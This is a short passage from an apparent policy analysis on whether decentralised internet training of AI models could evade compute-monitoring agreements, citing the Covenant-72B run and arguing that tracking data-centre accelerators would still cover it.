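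Training over the internet could undermine this approach because it might not need a large site. Ansari warns that if distributed training continues to scale, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade, and cites decentralised models of up to 10 billion parameters. Covenant-72B has since passed that size, but its organisers expected participants to use data-centre accelerators. An agreement that tracked data-centre accelerators would therefore cover the hardware behind the largest decentralised run.
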